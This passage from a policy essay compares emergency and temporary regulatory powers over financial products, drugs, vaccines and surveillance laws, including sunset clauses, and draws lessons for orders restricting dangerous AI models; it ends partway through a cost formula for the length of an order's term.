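Since the 2019 order lapsed, ASIC has extended orders years past their first eighteen months, although parliament can disallow an extension (ASIC, 2024). Its ban on selling binary options to retail clients began on 3 May 2021 and would have expired on 7 October 2022, but ASIC extended it to 1 October 2031 (ASIC, 2022). The two credit orders were due to expire in January 2024 and now run until 1 October 2032 unless ASIC revokes them sooner, according to The Adviser's *Intervention order on short-term credit contracts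 extended*. These end dates follow from a general Australian rule under which most regulations lapse after about ten years, so they are weak evidence of how long ASIC expects the danger to last.

ASIC's order on contracts for difference limits leverage much as ESMA's did. Mosionek (2022), in *Australia extends product intervention in the Forex market by 5 years*, reported that ASIC had extended the order until 23 May 2027, after earlier suggesting 2031.

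There is a case for these extensions. Lenders quickly returned to a banned lending model during the gap of 2021 and 2022, and ASIC consulted and studied data from five licensed sellers before extending the binary options ban. But its claim that the ban had been "fully effective" in preventing losses is weak support for an extension, since licensed firms could no longer sell the product. For fast-changing AI models, an extension of this length would remove most of the reason for having a temporary power.

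### Fentanyl and its relatives

American drug regulators faced a similar problem with redesigned molecules. The Attorney General can restrict a drug for two years, but only after finding that this is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Relevant evidence includes actual abuse, diversion from legitimate suppliers, and secret manufacture or import. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991.

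For years the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which uses the power on the Attorney General's behalf, mostly banned drugs by name, so chemists could easily avoid a ban by changing the molecule slightly. Part of the fentanyl molecule is a short chain of three carbon atoms. Shortening the chain by one carbon gives acetyl fentanyl, which the DEA temporarily banned in July 2015. Adding a carbon instead gives butyryl fentanyl, which it banned in May 2016. Replacing part of the chain with a small ring gives furanyl fentanyl, banned that November.

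All three are opioids, but each counted as a new substance because the list banned drugs by name. The DEA therefore had to gather evidence and give 30 days' notice for each one. It always acted after the drug was in use, because much of its evidence came from people who had taken it, some of whom had died.

The DEA's class-wide order of February 2018 defined the banned drugs by structure instead. It covered any substance that differed from fentanyl through one or more of five kinds of chemical change, unless the law already listed it elsewhere or it was an approved medicine. One of the five, replacing the three-carbon chain with another group of the same general type, would have covered all three drugs above. The order also applied to chemicals nobody had made yet.

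Fewer new fentanyl-related drugs appeared on the American market after the order. The order may be only partly responsible, because China, the source of many of these drugs, imposed its own class-wide controls in May 2019. The search for substitutes also continued outside the banned family. Nitazenes are powerful opioids with a different basic structure, so the order did not cover them. The DEA temporarily banned one of them, isotonitazene, in August 2020 and seven more in April 2022.

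The 2018 order was hard to escape because it covered a broad class of chemicals. That breadth also made it hard to replace through the ordinary procedure, so Congress kept extending it until the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. Some researchers objected that the class could include harmless chemicals, or even useful medicines, and that the strictest controls made it harder to identify them.

### Definition by name, structure or effect

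A ban can define its target by naming a particular product, as the DEA's early orders did. The regulator can draft such a definition quickly and defend it easily, and everyone knows what it covers. But a seller can escape it by making a slightly different product.

A definition by structure describes how a product is built. The class-wide fentanyl order described chemical bonds, and ASIC's credit orders relied partly on contracts and legal exemptions. This kind of definition works well when the harmful effect depends closely on the structure. A slightly altered fentanyl molecule is often still an opioid, but a lender can earn the same fees under many kinds of contract, so ASIC's definition failed sooner.

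A definition by effect describes what the product does. It is hard to escape, but proving that it applies takes time. The 2019 order used one in part, because it added up everything the borrower paid, whichever company received it. The American rule on drug analogues, which dates from 1986, is a closer example. Broadly, it treats an unlisted substance meant for human consumption as a controlled drug if both its structure and its effects are substantially similar to those of a controlled drug. The rule covers new drugs without a new order, but prosecutors have to prove the similarity in each case, often with rival chemists giving evidence.

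An order that bans an AI model by name offers very little protection, because the developer can release the same weights under another name or version number in an afternoon. Users can also switch to a competitor's model that the order doesn't cover.

A regulator could define the banned class by the number of weights or the amount of computing power used in training, but neither has a fixed relationship to what a model can do. A developer could escape the ban by training a smaller model on the banned model's outputs, preserving much of the dangerous skill. The ban would also cover a large model even if effective safeguards prevented the harm the regulator was concerned about.

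Defining the banned product by its effect carries over best to AI models. An order could cover any model that scores above a set level on a specified test of a dangerous ability. Renaming the model would not change its score. Retraining would take it outside the order only if the ability fell below that level or safeguards reliably blocked it, and either would fix the problem.

Splitting a product into parts is the redesign that most resembles Cigno's. For example, one company's model could plan a cyberattack and another company's software could carry out the steps, and each part might pass a test alone. In the Cigno litigation, the court judged the product in the setting where customers used it. A regulator should likewise test the complete system that a user receives, including connected tools, and its order should bind associated companies that supply the parts. This would not stop a user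 from combining products from unrelated companies.

A definition by effect depends on a reliable test, and testing takes time. To act at once, the regulator might name a model in its first order and presume that the order also covers any version derived from that model. The developer could release a derived version by showing that it scores below the limit on the test. Australia's anti-avoidance rule shifts the burden of proof in a similar way, and the reason for doing so is just as strong here, since the developer knows how it trained the new version. The developer can also run the tests much faster than anyone could study thousands of untested chemicals.

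But the developer should not be the only one to run the tests, because it could train a model to do well on a published test while leaving the dangerous ability largely intact. The lenders did something similar when they kept within the 5% limit while their customers paid many times more. The regulator would need some tests that the developer has not seen, and the power to add new ones during the order's term.

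## Emergency withdrawal of medicines

ESMA and ASIC issued their orders against products that firms had been free to sell. A new medicine can't be sold without a regulator's approval, so an emergency order suspends a permission the regulator gave. The regulator already has the company's trial results and receives reports of harm from doctors and patients, so it should be able to act faster than a financial regulator, and sometimes does.

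### The power to act on an "imminent hazard"

The US Food and Drug Administration must ordinarily notify a drug's manufacturer and offer it a hearing before withdrawing the drug, which stays on sale in the meantime. Since 1962 the law has also let the health secretary suspend an approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing on whether to withdraw the approval permanently.

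The FDA's definition in eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* describes an imminent hazard as a danger that needs immediate correction to prevent injury and is too serious to continue during a hearing. The injury need not have happened yet. The FDA considers how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be. A similar trigger would suit AI because a regulator would want to act before the first disaster.

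The law sets no end date for a suspension. The expedited hearing is supposed to force a second decision, as an expiry date does elsewhere, but it can do so only if it is held. The scope of a suspension is well designed, however. Under eCFR's *Suspension of approval of an abbreviated new drug application*, suspending a drug also suspends its generic copies, so competitors cannot keep selling the same molecule.

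### Phenformin in 1977

Phenformin was a pill that lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. The manufacturers changed the label in January 1977, but sales continued.

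On 22 April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend phenformin. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Califano issued the suspension order on 25 July and gave the manufacturers 90 days to end general sales. This chronology comes from *Forsham v. Califano* (Corcoran, 1977), in which a federal judge refused to block the order, the first that any secretary had issued under the suspension power.

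The order came 94 days after the petition and took full effect after 184 days, which is hardly faster than ESMA's ban on binary options.

The FDA's staff estimated that phenformin caused between 0.25 and 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year per 1,000 users. With half of these cases fatal, that meant 0.125 to 2 deaths per 1,000 users a year, or between four and 60 deaths a month nationwide. Califano did not need a narrower range, because even the lowest estimate was about five times the death rate of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients when doctors used them properly. A regulator with equally rough estimates of an AI model's dangers could likewise ask whether the lowest credible figure is already too high.

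Corcoran lists the five factors that Califano weighed:

- how severe the harm could be before the ordinary proceedings ended
- how likely that harm was
- the risk to current patients of losing the drug suddenly, given the other treatments available
- how likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal anyway
- whether some other measure would protect the public

The staff expected the ordinary proceedings to take another six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people could die. Califano concluded that new warnings would not reduce use of the drug fast enough.

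He allowed 90 days because patients needed time to change treatment. A small number for whom the benefits outweighed the risks could still get phenformin through a limited distribution system. But at the staff's highest estimate, 180 people would have died in those 90 days if use had not fallen. An order against a widely used AI model would involve a similar choice, since some customers may have built important services on the model and be unable to replace it quickly.

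### Why the power has hardly been used since

Phenformin remains the one well-known use of the power, partly because Congress wanted its use to be rare. A Senate committee wrote in 1962 that the secretary should use it "only in the exceptional case of an emergency" that other means could not correct. Congress also barred the secretary from delegating the decision, so a cabinet member has to take personal responsibility for a technical judgment that the FDA's scientists are better placed to make.

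The preference for other means also decided a later case. In the 1980s the Health Research Group petitioned against phenylbutazone and a closely related anti-inflammatory drug, claiming that two blood disorders killed 25.3 of every million users. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that seven months later the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, asked for label changes instead. The claimed death rate was about a fifth of the lowest annual estimate for phenformin, so Heckler may well have been right, but seven months is a long time to take to decide whether there is an emergency.

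The FDA has no quick measure of its own short of suspension. In February 2026 a federal court in Louisiana, hearing a dispute over the abortion drug mifepristone, asked what interim orders the agency could issue if it discovered a danger. According to the FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), there are none apart from the secretary's suspension. The agency can order a manufacturer to change a drug's label, but if the manufacturer disagrees, the successive deadlines add up to about 90 days. To change special rules on who may prescribe or dispense a drug, the FDA can give the manufacturer 120 days to propose a change and then take up to 180 days to decide on it. The agency can move faster, but much depends on whether the manufacturer cooperates.

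American drug law therefore has a drastic measure that only a cabinet member can order, and milder ones that can take months. A law on AI models could avoid this gap by letting officials narrowly restrict a model's capabilities within days, while reserving complete withdrawal for someone more senior.

### Asking the company to stop

In practice, the FDA often asks the manufacturer to withdraw a drug voluntarily. In April 2020, for example, it wrote to every manufacturer of the heartburn drug ranitidine with this request.

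Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on the company's agreement. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA could not order a label change at the time, and the two sides did not agree on a warning until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, almost four years after the first trial was published. It did so without an order, within days of learning that patients in another of its own trials had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib as on a placebo. Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes in 2007.

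Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. In 2025 two young patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and in June its maker, Sarepta, stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. A third person then died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same kind of virus to deliver genes (AABB, *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths*, 2025).

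On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused, according to the patient organization PPMD (2025). Sarepta said it saw "no new or changed safety signals" among patients who could still walk (quoted in Myshko, 2025, *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No*). In its *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025), the company also pointed out that the third death involved a different disease, dose and manufacturing process.

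The FDA had other ways to put pressure on the company. On the day of the refusal, the agency halted Sarepta's trials for another muscle disease. It also revoked a special status it had granted the company's gene-delivery technology only a month earlier (BioSpace, *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments*). Three days later, Sarepta announced that it would pause all American shipments from the close of business on 22 July (PPMD, *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S*, 2025).

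By 30 July the company had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, as the FDA had recommended. Investigators had concluded that the therapy did not cause the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). Shipments for other patients remained on hold, and in November the FDA limited the approved use to patients who could walk.

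Shipments stopped four days after the FDA's request, much faster than ESMA or the FCA had managed with formal orders. But the FDA did not have to make a formal finding, publish a full justification or set an end date. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Sarepta gave way because of the evidence or because it needed the agency's goodwill for its other products. Informal requests are therefore fast but vulnerable to capture. A government that buys a developer's models, or controls its exports, could apply the same kind of pressure. One safeguard would be to require an AI regulator to publish each request to withdraw a model, with its reasons and the developer's answer.

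A request is also more persuasive when the regulator can follow it with an order. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) that a suspension takes a product off the market almost immediately, potentially giving the regulator formidable leverage in negotiations. The FDA used its suspension power a month after the dispute with Sarepta.

### One vaccine and several regulators

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease causing fever and joint pain that sometimes lasts for years. It contains a weakened live form of the virus. In spring 2025 regulators received reports that some people, most of them elderly, had become seriously ill after vaccination.

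The European Union can restrict a medicine while it investigates. If a member state or the European Commission thinks a safety problem needs urgent action, it can start a review. *Referral procedures*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), calls this an Article 107i procedure. A similar procedure, under Article 20 of a separate regulation, covers medicines like Ixchiq that the Commission has authorized for the whole EU. According to EMA guidance, the agency's safety committee can in exceptional cases adopt temporary measures at its first meeting, before it has assessed all the evidence. The Commission then makes them binding. A national regulator can also suspend a medicine on its own territory until the EU decides, but it must give the other national regulators its reasons by the next working day.

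The Ixchiq review began on 5 May. Two days later EMA (2025) announced that nobody aged 65 or over should receive the vaccine during the review. It knew of 17 serious adverse events, including two deaths, and had not established that the vaccine caused them. Nearly all were in older people, but the trials had mainly involved younger people. The restriction therefore covered the group for whom the evidence was weakest and left the vaccine available to everyone else.

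In July the committee recommended lifting the restriction, although the evidence of harm had grown to 28 serious cases and three deaths by EMA's count. But older people are also at greater risk from chikungunya itself, and EMA decided that people of any age could have the vaccine if they faced a significant risk of infection. The Commission issued its binding decision on 12 September, according to EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025).

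None of the financial regulators had replaced a temporary measure with something milder. Yet EMA announced the committee's recommendation only after 67 days, and the binding decision took another 63. A law on AI should provide a quick way to lift an order as well as to impose one.

In May, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had also advised against giving Ixchiq to older people. On 6 August the FDA approved stronger warnings. It then found four additional reports of serious adverse events, one of them in a 55-year-old man with symptoms resembling meningitis or encephalitis. On 21 August it asked the manufacturer, Valneva, whether it would voluntarily stop distribution. Valneva did not indicate that it would, and the FDA (2025) suspended the license at 1:35 the next afternoon.

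The FDA could move this fast because vaccines come under a separate rule, which requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a vaccine is unsafe for an intended use and therefore a danger to health. The head of the agency's center for vaccines and similar products can make the decision without the health secretary.

The suspension was fast, but the case for it is less convincing. Prasad's *Suspension of Biologics License 1909* gives the reasons of the official who ordered it, including an FDA analysis that compared the hospitalizations the vaccine would prevent with the serious adverse events it would cause among travelers to a large outbreak. The last column below comes from the reports and estimated doses in the same memorandum. All figures are per 100,000 doses.

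| Length of trip | Age | Hospitalizations prevented | Serious events, FDA analysis | Serious events, from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks | Under 65 | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Up to 4 weeks | 65 and over | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 6 months | Under 65 | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 6 months | 65 and over | 220 | 250 | 136 |

In the FDA's analysis, the vaccine does more harm than good in every row. If one uses the reported cases instead, it does more good than harm for six-month trips. Doctors and patients fail to report many adverse events, so the true rate is probably higher than the last column suggests. But the FDA estimated almost twice the risk for younger people as for older people, the opposite of the pattern in the reports. Prasad also argued that no trial had yet shown directly that Ixchiq prevents disease. If it works less well than the FDA assumed, the balance of benefit and harm is worse.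 Even so, these figures support restricting the vaccine's use for short trips more than suspending it completely.

George Tidmarsh was the center's acting director when it approved the new warnings, and Vinayak Prasad was its director when it suspended the license sixteen days later. The change of director, as well as the four new reports, may have influenced the suspension. A low threshold for action and a single decision-maker allow a fast order, but make it depend heavily on who decides.

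The suspension never led to a final decision. Valneva sent a formal response and was waiting for more information when the FDA blocked further trials in January 2026, after another serious case abroad. Valneva then withdrew its American license application, 150 days after the suspension (Valneva, 2026). An order without an expiry date can end with the company giving up before the regulator has settled the question.

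In October 2026 Britain revoked the vaccine's license based on safety data it already had, while the EU and Canada kept theirs after similar reviews. The company disagreed with the British decision but did not appeal because its sales there were small (Valneva, 2026). The lack of an appeal is therefore weak evidence that the decision was legally sound. The developer of a leading AI model would have far more money at stake and would probably go to court.

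### Nine years of restrictions that failed

Hospitals gave patients fluids containing hydroxyethyl starch after sudden blood loss. In 2013, after evidence of kidney damage and deaths, the EU told doctors not to use these fluids in certain patients, including the critically ill and those with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

Many doctors kept giving hydroxyethyl-starch fluids to patients at risk after the first restrictions. Two studies of how hospitals used the fluids led EMA's safety committee to recommend suspension in January 2018, as Mondaq reports. The European Commission kept them on sale that July with new warnings and a controlled access program, according to EMA. Another study showed that doctors were still giving the fluids to patients at risk. The Commission confirmed the suspension on 24 May 2022 and let member states delay it for up to 18 months if public health required,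 as EMA's *Hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion recommended for suspension from the market* (2022) explains. Some patients may therefore have remained exposed for more than ten years after the first restrictions.

A narrow restriction was better in theory because it kept the fluids available for patients who might benefit. But it relied on doctors across many hospitals following the label, and regulators needed special studies to find out whether they did. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it let a developer rely on terms of use that forbid dangerous requests. For a hosted model, it would be better to have the developer block those requests on its own servers, because the regulator can test the block within days. The order could also specify what happens if the block fails, so that the regulator does not need to start a new review.

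### How long withdrawals take

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, provide the broadest evidence on the delay between the first report of harm and withdrawal. They searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization records, reference books and medical databases for medicines that regulators or companies had withdrawn because of suspected harm, then looked for the earliest published report of that harm.

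| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Some of the delay between report and withdrawal was unavoidable. A first report may describe a single patient whose illness had another cause, and it takes time to establish whether the drug was responsible. But products whose harms were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after the first report, so better monitoring doesn't guarantee a faster decision.

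Withdrawals of recent drugs may also look faster than they are. The sample includes only withdrawn products, and the last withdrawal was in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it left the market within about eight years.

The evidence behind these decisions was often weak. For 71% of the products, the best available evidence was case reports, which describe individual patients or small groups. That share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contained only 26 products. Regulators have evidently been willing to withdraw drugs without a controlled trial. Requiring conclusive proof before any order against an AI model would therefore be stricter than normal practice in medicine.

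Countries also reached very different decisions. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. European countries withdrew 309 and African countries 63, partly because many African regulators lack the staff and systems to monitor drugs. Wealth does not fully explain the differences, however. Twenty years after the United States removed phenformin, *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem in Italy* (Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali, 1997) described the harm it was still causing. A newer study, *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, found that some governments' essential medicines lists include drugs that other countries have withdrawn.

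A hosted AI model can be available in most of the world on the day it is released. If regulators disagree about AI models as often as they do about medicines, users in a country that bans a model will usually be able to reach it through another country.

### Approval on condition

Conditional approval works the opposite way from a temporary ban, because the company can sell the product while it collects the evidence. Under the American version, accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a measure that probably predicts a benefit, such as antibody levels in the blood. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Ixchiq had this kind of approval.

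Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. The follow-up trial required under that approval found no benefit in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested it and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the FDA took 207 days to review Makena for approval and more than four times as long to remove it.

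In December 2022 Congress created a faster procedure for withdrawing such drugs. The company can still meet the head of the FDA or a deputy and appeal in writing, and the public can comment, but there is no longer a full formal hearing. The FDA first used the procedure on the cancer drug Pepaxto, taking about seven months from proposal to final decision in 2023 and 2024. That is much faster than before, though Pepaxto was an easy case because its manufacturer had already stopped selling it in the United States.

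The reform still lets an approval continue if the FDA does nothing after a failed trial. In the EU, a conditional authorization lasts one year, and the company loses it unless it applies for renewal with evidence. Lawmakers face the same choice about who has to act when an order against an AI model expires. A law could let the model return automatically or require the developer to show first that its safeguards work.

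### What an AI regulator would have to work with

Medicines regulators learn about harm mainly from case reports, which work reasonably well because an injured patient usually sees a doctor, who may know what the patient took. Laboratory tests can sometimes settle the cause, as with the five Ixchiq patients who tested positive for the vaccine strain of the virus. The victim of a cyberattack will seldom know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. The developer of a hosted model may have logs that show exactly what happened, and these could be better evidence than most medical reports. A regulator needs a legal right to see them, with protection for users' privacy. For open-weight models, there may be no logs.

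Prior licensing gives a medicines regulator a file on every product and a licence it can suspend. It also slows the regulator down, because a licensed company can demand a hearing and officials may be reluctant to admit that they approved a dangerous drug. An AI regulator without a licensing scheme would avoid those problems but would know much less when an emergency began. It could get some of that information by requiring developers to hand over their safety tests at release, without approving the model first.

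Access to data matters most in the first few days. The FDA asked Valneva for distribution figures on 15 August and used them in its decision a week later. An AI regulator would need comparable figures on who uses a model and for what. It would also need access to the model itself so that it could repeat dangerous tests without hurting anyone, whereas phenformin's regulators had to estimate the drug's death rate from patients who had already died.

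## What happens when a time limit runs out

A temporary intervention power can have two time limits. Each order has a term, and its end makes the regulator look again at the danger the order addressed. The power itself can also have a sunset clause, which makes politicians decide again whether any regulator should have it.

Most of the evidence concerns sunset clauses, because legislatures have used them for decades. It applies only partly to temporary intervention orders, since renewing a law takes a majority in each chamber, while a regulator's board may be able to renew an order at a single meeting.

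### An order can outlast the power behind it

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target. A special court approved the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time. Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order already in force under the law continues until its own expiry date. The court last approved the procedures on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, so the agencies can continue collecting messages until March 2027.

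The surveillance court had considered a similar provision in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. It held that directives issued to companies before the expiry remained in effect.

A law on AI models would need a similar saving clause. Without one, a deadlock in the legislature could release every restricted model on the same day. But a saving clause also weakens the sunset, because politicians have less reason to decide if they know that nothing will stop when the law expires. The court gave its approval about five weeks before Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April, and that approval will outlast the law by nine months. The problem is small if orders last a few weeks. If they last as long as ASIC's, some of which run until 2031 or 2032, bans could continue for years after parliament had withdrawn the power.

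### What Congress did at its deadlines

Supporters of sunset clauses expect a deadline to produce a proper review. The history of four American laws suggests that it sometimes does.

| Law | Renewals, including stopgaps | Lapses | Renewals that changed the rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, business records and roving wiretaps | 9 | 2 | 2 (2006 and 2015) | Expired in March 2020 |
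| FISA Section 702 | 7 | 1 | 2 (2018 and 2024) | Expired in June 2026 |
| Assault weapons ban | 0 | 1 | None | Expired in September 2004 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | 3 | 2 | 0 | Due to expire on 11 December |

Congress changed the rules in four of these 19 renewals. Many of the others were stopgaps, the shortest lasting less than two weeks.

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two let investigators obtain business records and follow a suspect who kept changing phones. In May 2011, Congress renewed both for four years without changing them.

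At the time, the National Security Agency was secretly using the business records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and when the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that the sunset clause had opened the way for the debate. The clause probably helped, because opponents only had to block a renewal, not win a repeal. But the 2011 deadline had achieved nothing, because few people outside the government knew about the collection. An AI regulator should therefore publish its test results well before it decides on a renewal, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

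The two provisions expired again in March 2020. The House had passed its own renewal bill but did not vote on the Senate's short extension as the coronavirus pandemic spread, and the two chambers never agreed on a final text. Congress had renewed these powers nine times, and nobody had shown that the country no longer needed them. Investigators could still use the provisions in cases that had begun before they expired.

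Section 702 had a more serious debate. Its main critics want the FBI to obtain a warrant before searching the collected messages for those of Americans, and Congress argued about this for months without settling it. In April 2026 Republican leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress extended the law only until 30 April. A second stopgap lasted until 12 June. The House rejected another extension the day before that deadline, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

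The 2024 renewal accomplished more, because it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for these searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI counted 119,383 searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Congress deserves only part of the credit for this drop, since the FBI had adopted the procedures before they became law. The approaching deadline may have been one reason it did so.

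The timing of a renewal also affects who decides. In November 2026, supporters of Section 702 wanted to restore it through the annual defense bill, before a new Congress took office. Baratta expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the program (*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyberattacks. It has support from both parties, but it has lapsed twice, for six weeks in late 2025 and for a few days in early 2026 (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)). Senator Rand Paul, a committee chair, has blocked a long renewal (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). He wants it to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies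 to restrict speech. The renewal of an AI power could be blocked in the same way over an issue that has little to do with AI.

The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from taking part. But the repeated deadlines have not improved the law. The act does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), and each extension has left its content unchanged.

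Congress made the February 2026 renewal of CISA 2015 retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A retroactive renewal can restore a company's legal protection for the weeks of a lapse. It would not work for a ban on a dangerous AI model, because a later law cannot undo what people did with the model during the lapse.

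The assault weapons ban of 1994 expired after ten years, and Congress never renewed it. Researchers who evaluated it for the Justice Department in 2004 could not clearly credit it with any fall in gun violence. But they thought it was still too early for a firm verdict, because the law had exempted weapons and large magazines that people already owned, and millions of those magazines were still in circulation. A temporary order against open weights would be hard to evaluate for the same reason if many people had already downloaded them.

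By contrast, Congress made the federal tax credit for research permanent in December 2015. It had introduced the credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and had extended it 16 times by June 2015 (Sjoblom, 2015, *More on tax extenders and shakedowns*).

### How Texas reviews its agencies

Texas has a more organized system. Under a 1977 law, many state agencies have an expiry date, after which they close unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, typically for 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the procedure:

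1. The agency evaluates itself, and the commission's staff then investigate whether the state still needs it.
2. The staff publish a report with recommendations.
3. The commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes.
4. The legislature decides. An agency it abolishes can take up to a year to wind down.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, equal to 7% of the number of reviews, and another 54 (9%) whose work it transferred or merged. Change was much more common than closure, as 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. The commission is reporting on its own success, and some of the changes were probably minor, but Congress revised the four laws above far less often.

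Preparation probably explains much of the difference. In Texas, staff begin their review more than a year before the legislature decides, and their report is public before the vote. A sunset clause on an AI power should come with a similar review, perhaps every five years, by people who do not work for the regulator.

Even under this system, an agency can come close to expiring by accident. In 2009 the bill to continue Texas's transportation department failed, and the legislature needed a special session to keep the department going, according to the Texas Comptroller. Legislators may also use sunset review for reasons other than good government. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes it as a bargaining tool that legislatures can use to reduce the executive's influence over state boards.

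### Learning, lobbying and expectations

Gersen argues that temporary laws let a legislature learn before it commits itself. Kysar replies that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that repeated deadlines give lobbyists steady work. Each is partly right about Congress. In 2015 it acted on what it had learned about phone records, but it has kept extending the cyber law unchanged.

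Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's argument compelling for taxes but consider it too broad as a general rule. In their view, the choice between a lasting and a temporary law depends on many factors.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, which tries out a rule for a limited period, often on part of the population, and includes a plan for evaluating it. An AI regulator lifting an order could similarly restore a capability to a small share of users first, compare their activity with everyone else's, and then decide whether to restore it to the rest. This would be reckless if a single misuse could be catastrophic, but it might work where the risk is fraud or minor cyberattacks.

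*The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) treats expectations about renewal as no less important than renewal itself. A developer that expects the regulator to renew an order whatever happens has little reason to repair its model, and one that expects the order to lapse whatever happens can wait for it to end.

*After the sunset* argues that an expired law can still influence behavior, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. A developer that has built a good filter might keep it after a temporary order expires. But the Australian lenders who brought back a banned lending model show that a regulator cannot rely on this.

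### When an order is worth issuing

A simple calculation can help with the first decision, although nobody has measured the necessary figures for a real AI order. Let p be the chance that the harm is real. (In the formula near the beginning, p was the chance that the ban was a mistake.) Let H be the harm it would cause each week, and C the weekly cost of the ban in lost use. An order that prevents all of the harm saves pH a week on average, so it is worth issuing if:

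p > C/H

Suppose C is $5 million and H is $100 million. The threshold is then 5%, so a regulator that is 90% sure a model is harmless should still restrict it, because the remaining 10% is above the threshold. A narrow capability restriction might cost only $1 million a week, which would lower the threshold to 1%.

The threshold is higher when users can switch to a similar model, because the order then prevents only a share e of the harm and the condition becomes p > C/(eH). If C is 5% of H and the order prevents only a tenth of the harm, the regulator needs to be more than 50% sure. The threshold also rises when a model's open weights have already spread.

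The formula assumes that the regulator can estimate C and H and that a loss twice as large is twice as bad. A legislature that wants to be especially careful about disasters would choose a lower threshold.

### How long a term should last

While an order is in force, new evidence may justify lifting it, such as proof that the developer has repaired the safeguards. Suppose such evidence arrives at a rate of λ a week, so that λ = 0.1 means an average wait of ten weeks. The regulator acts on the evidence only at reviews, which take place every T weeks and cost K each.

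Reviews therefore cost K/T a week. The chance that the evidence arrives during a given term is roughly λT, and it then waits about half a term for the next review. During that wait the ban costs C a week and achieves nothing. The expected waste is λT × C × T/2 per term, or λCT/2 a week, which makes the total weekly cost:

K/T + λCT/2

Longer terms reduce the cost of reviews but increase the waste. The total is smallest when:

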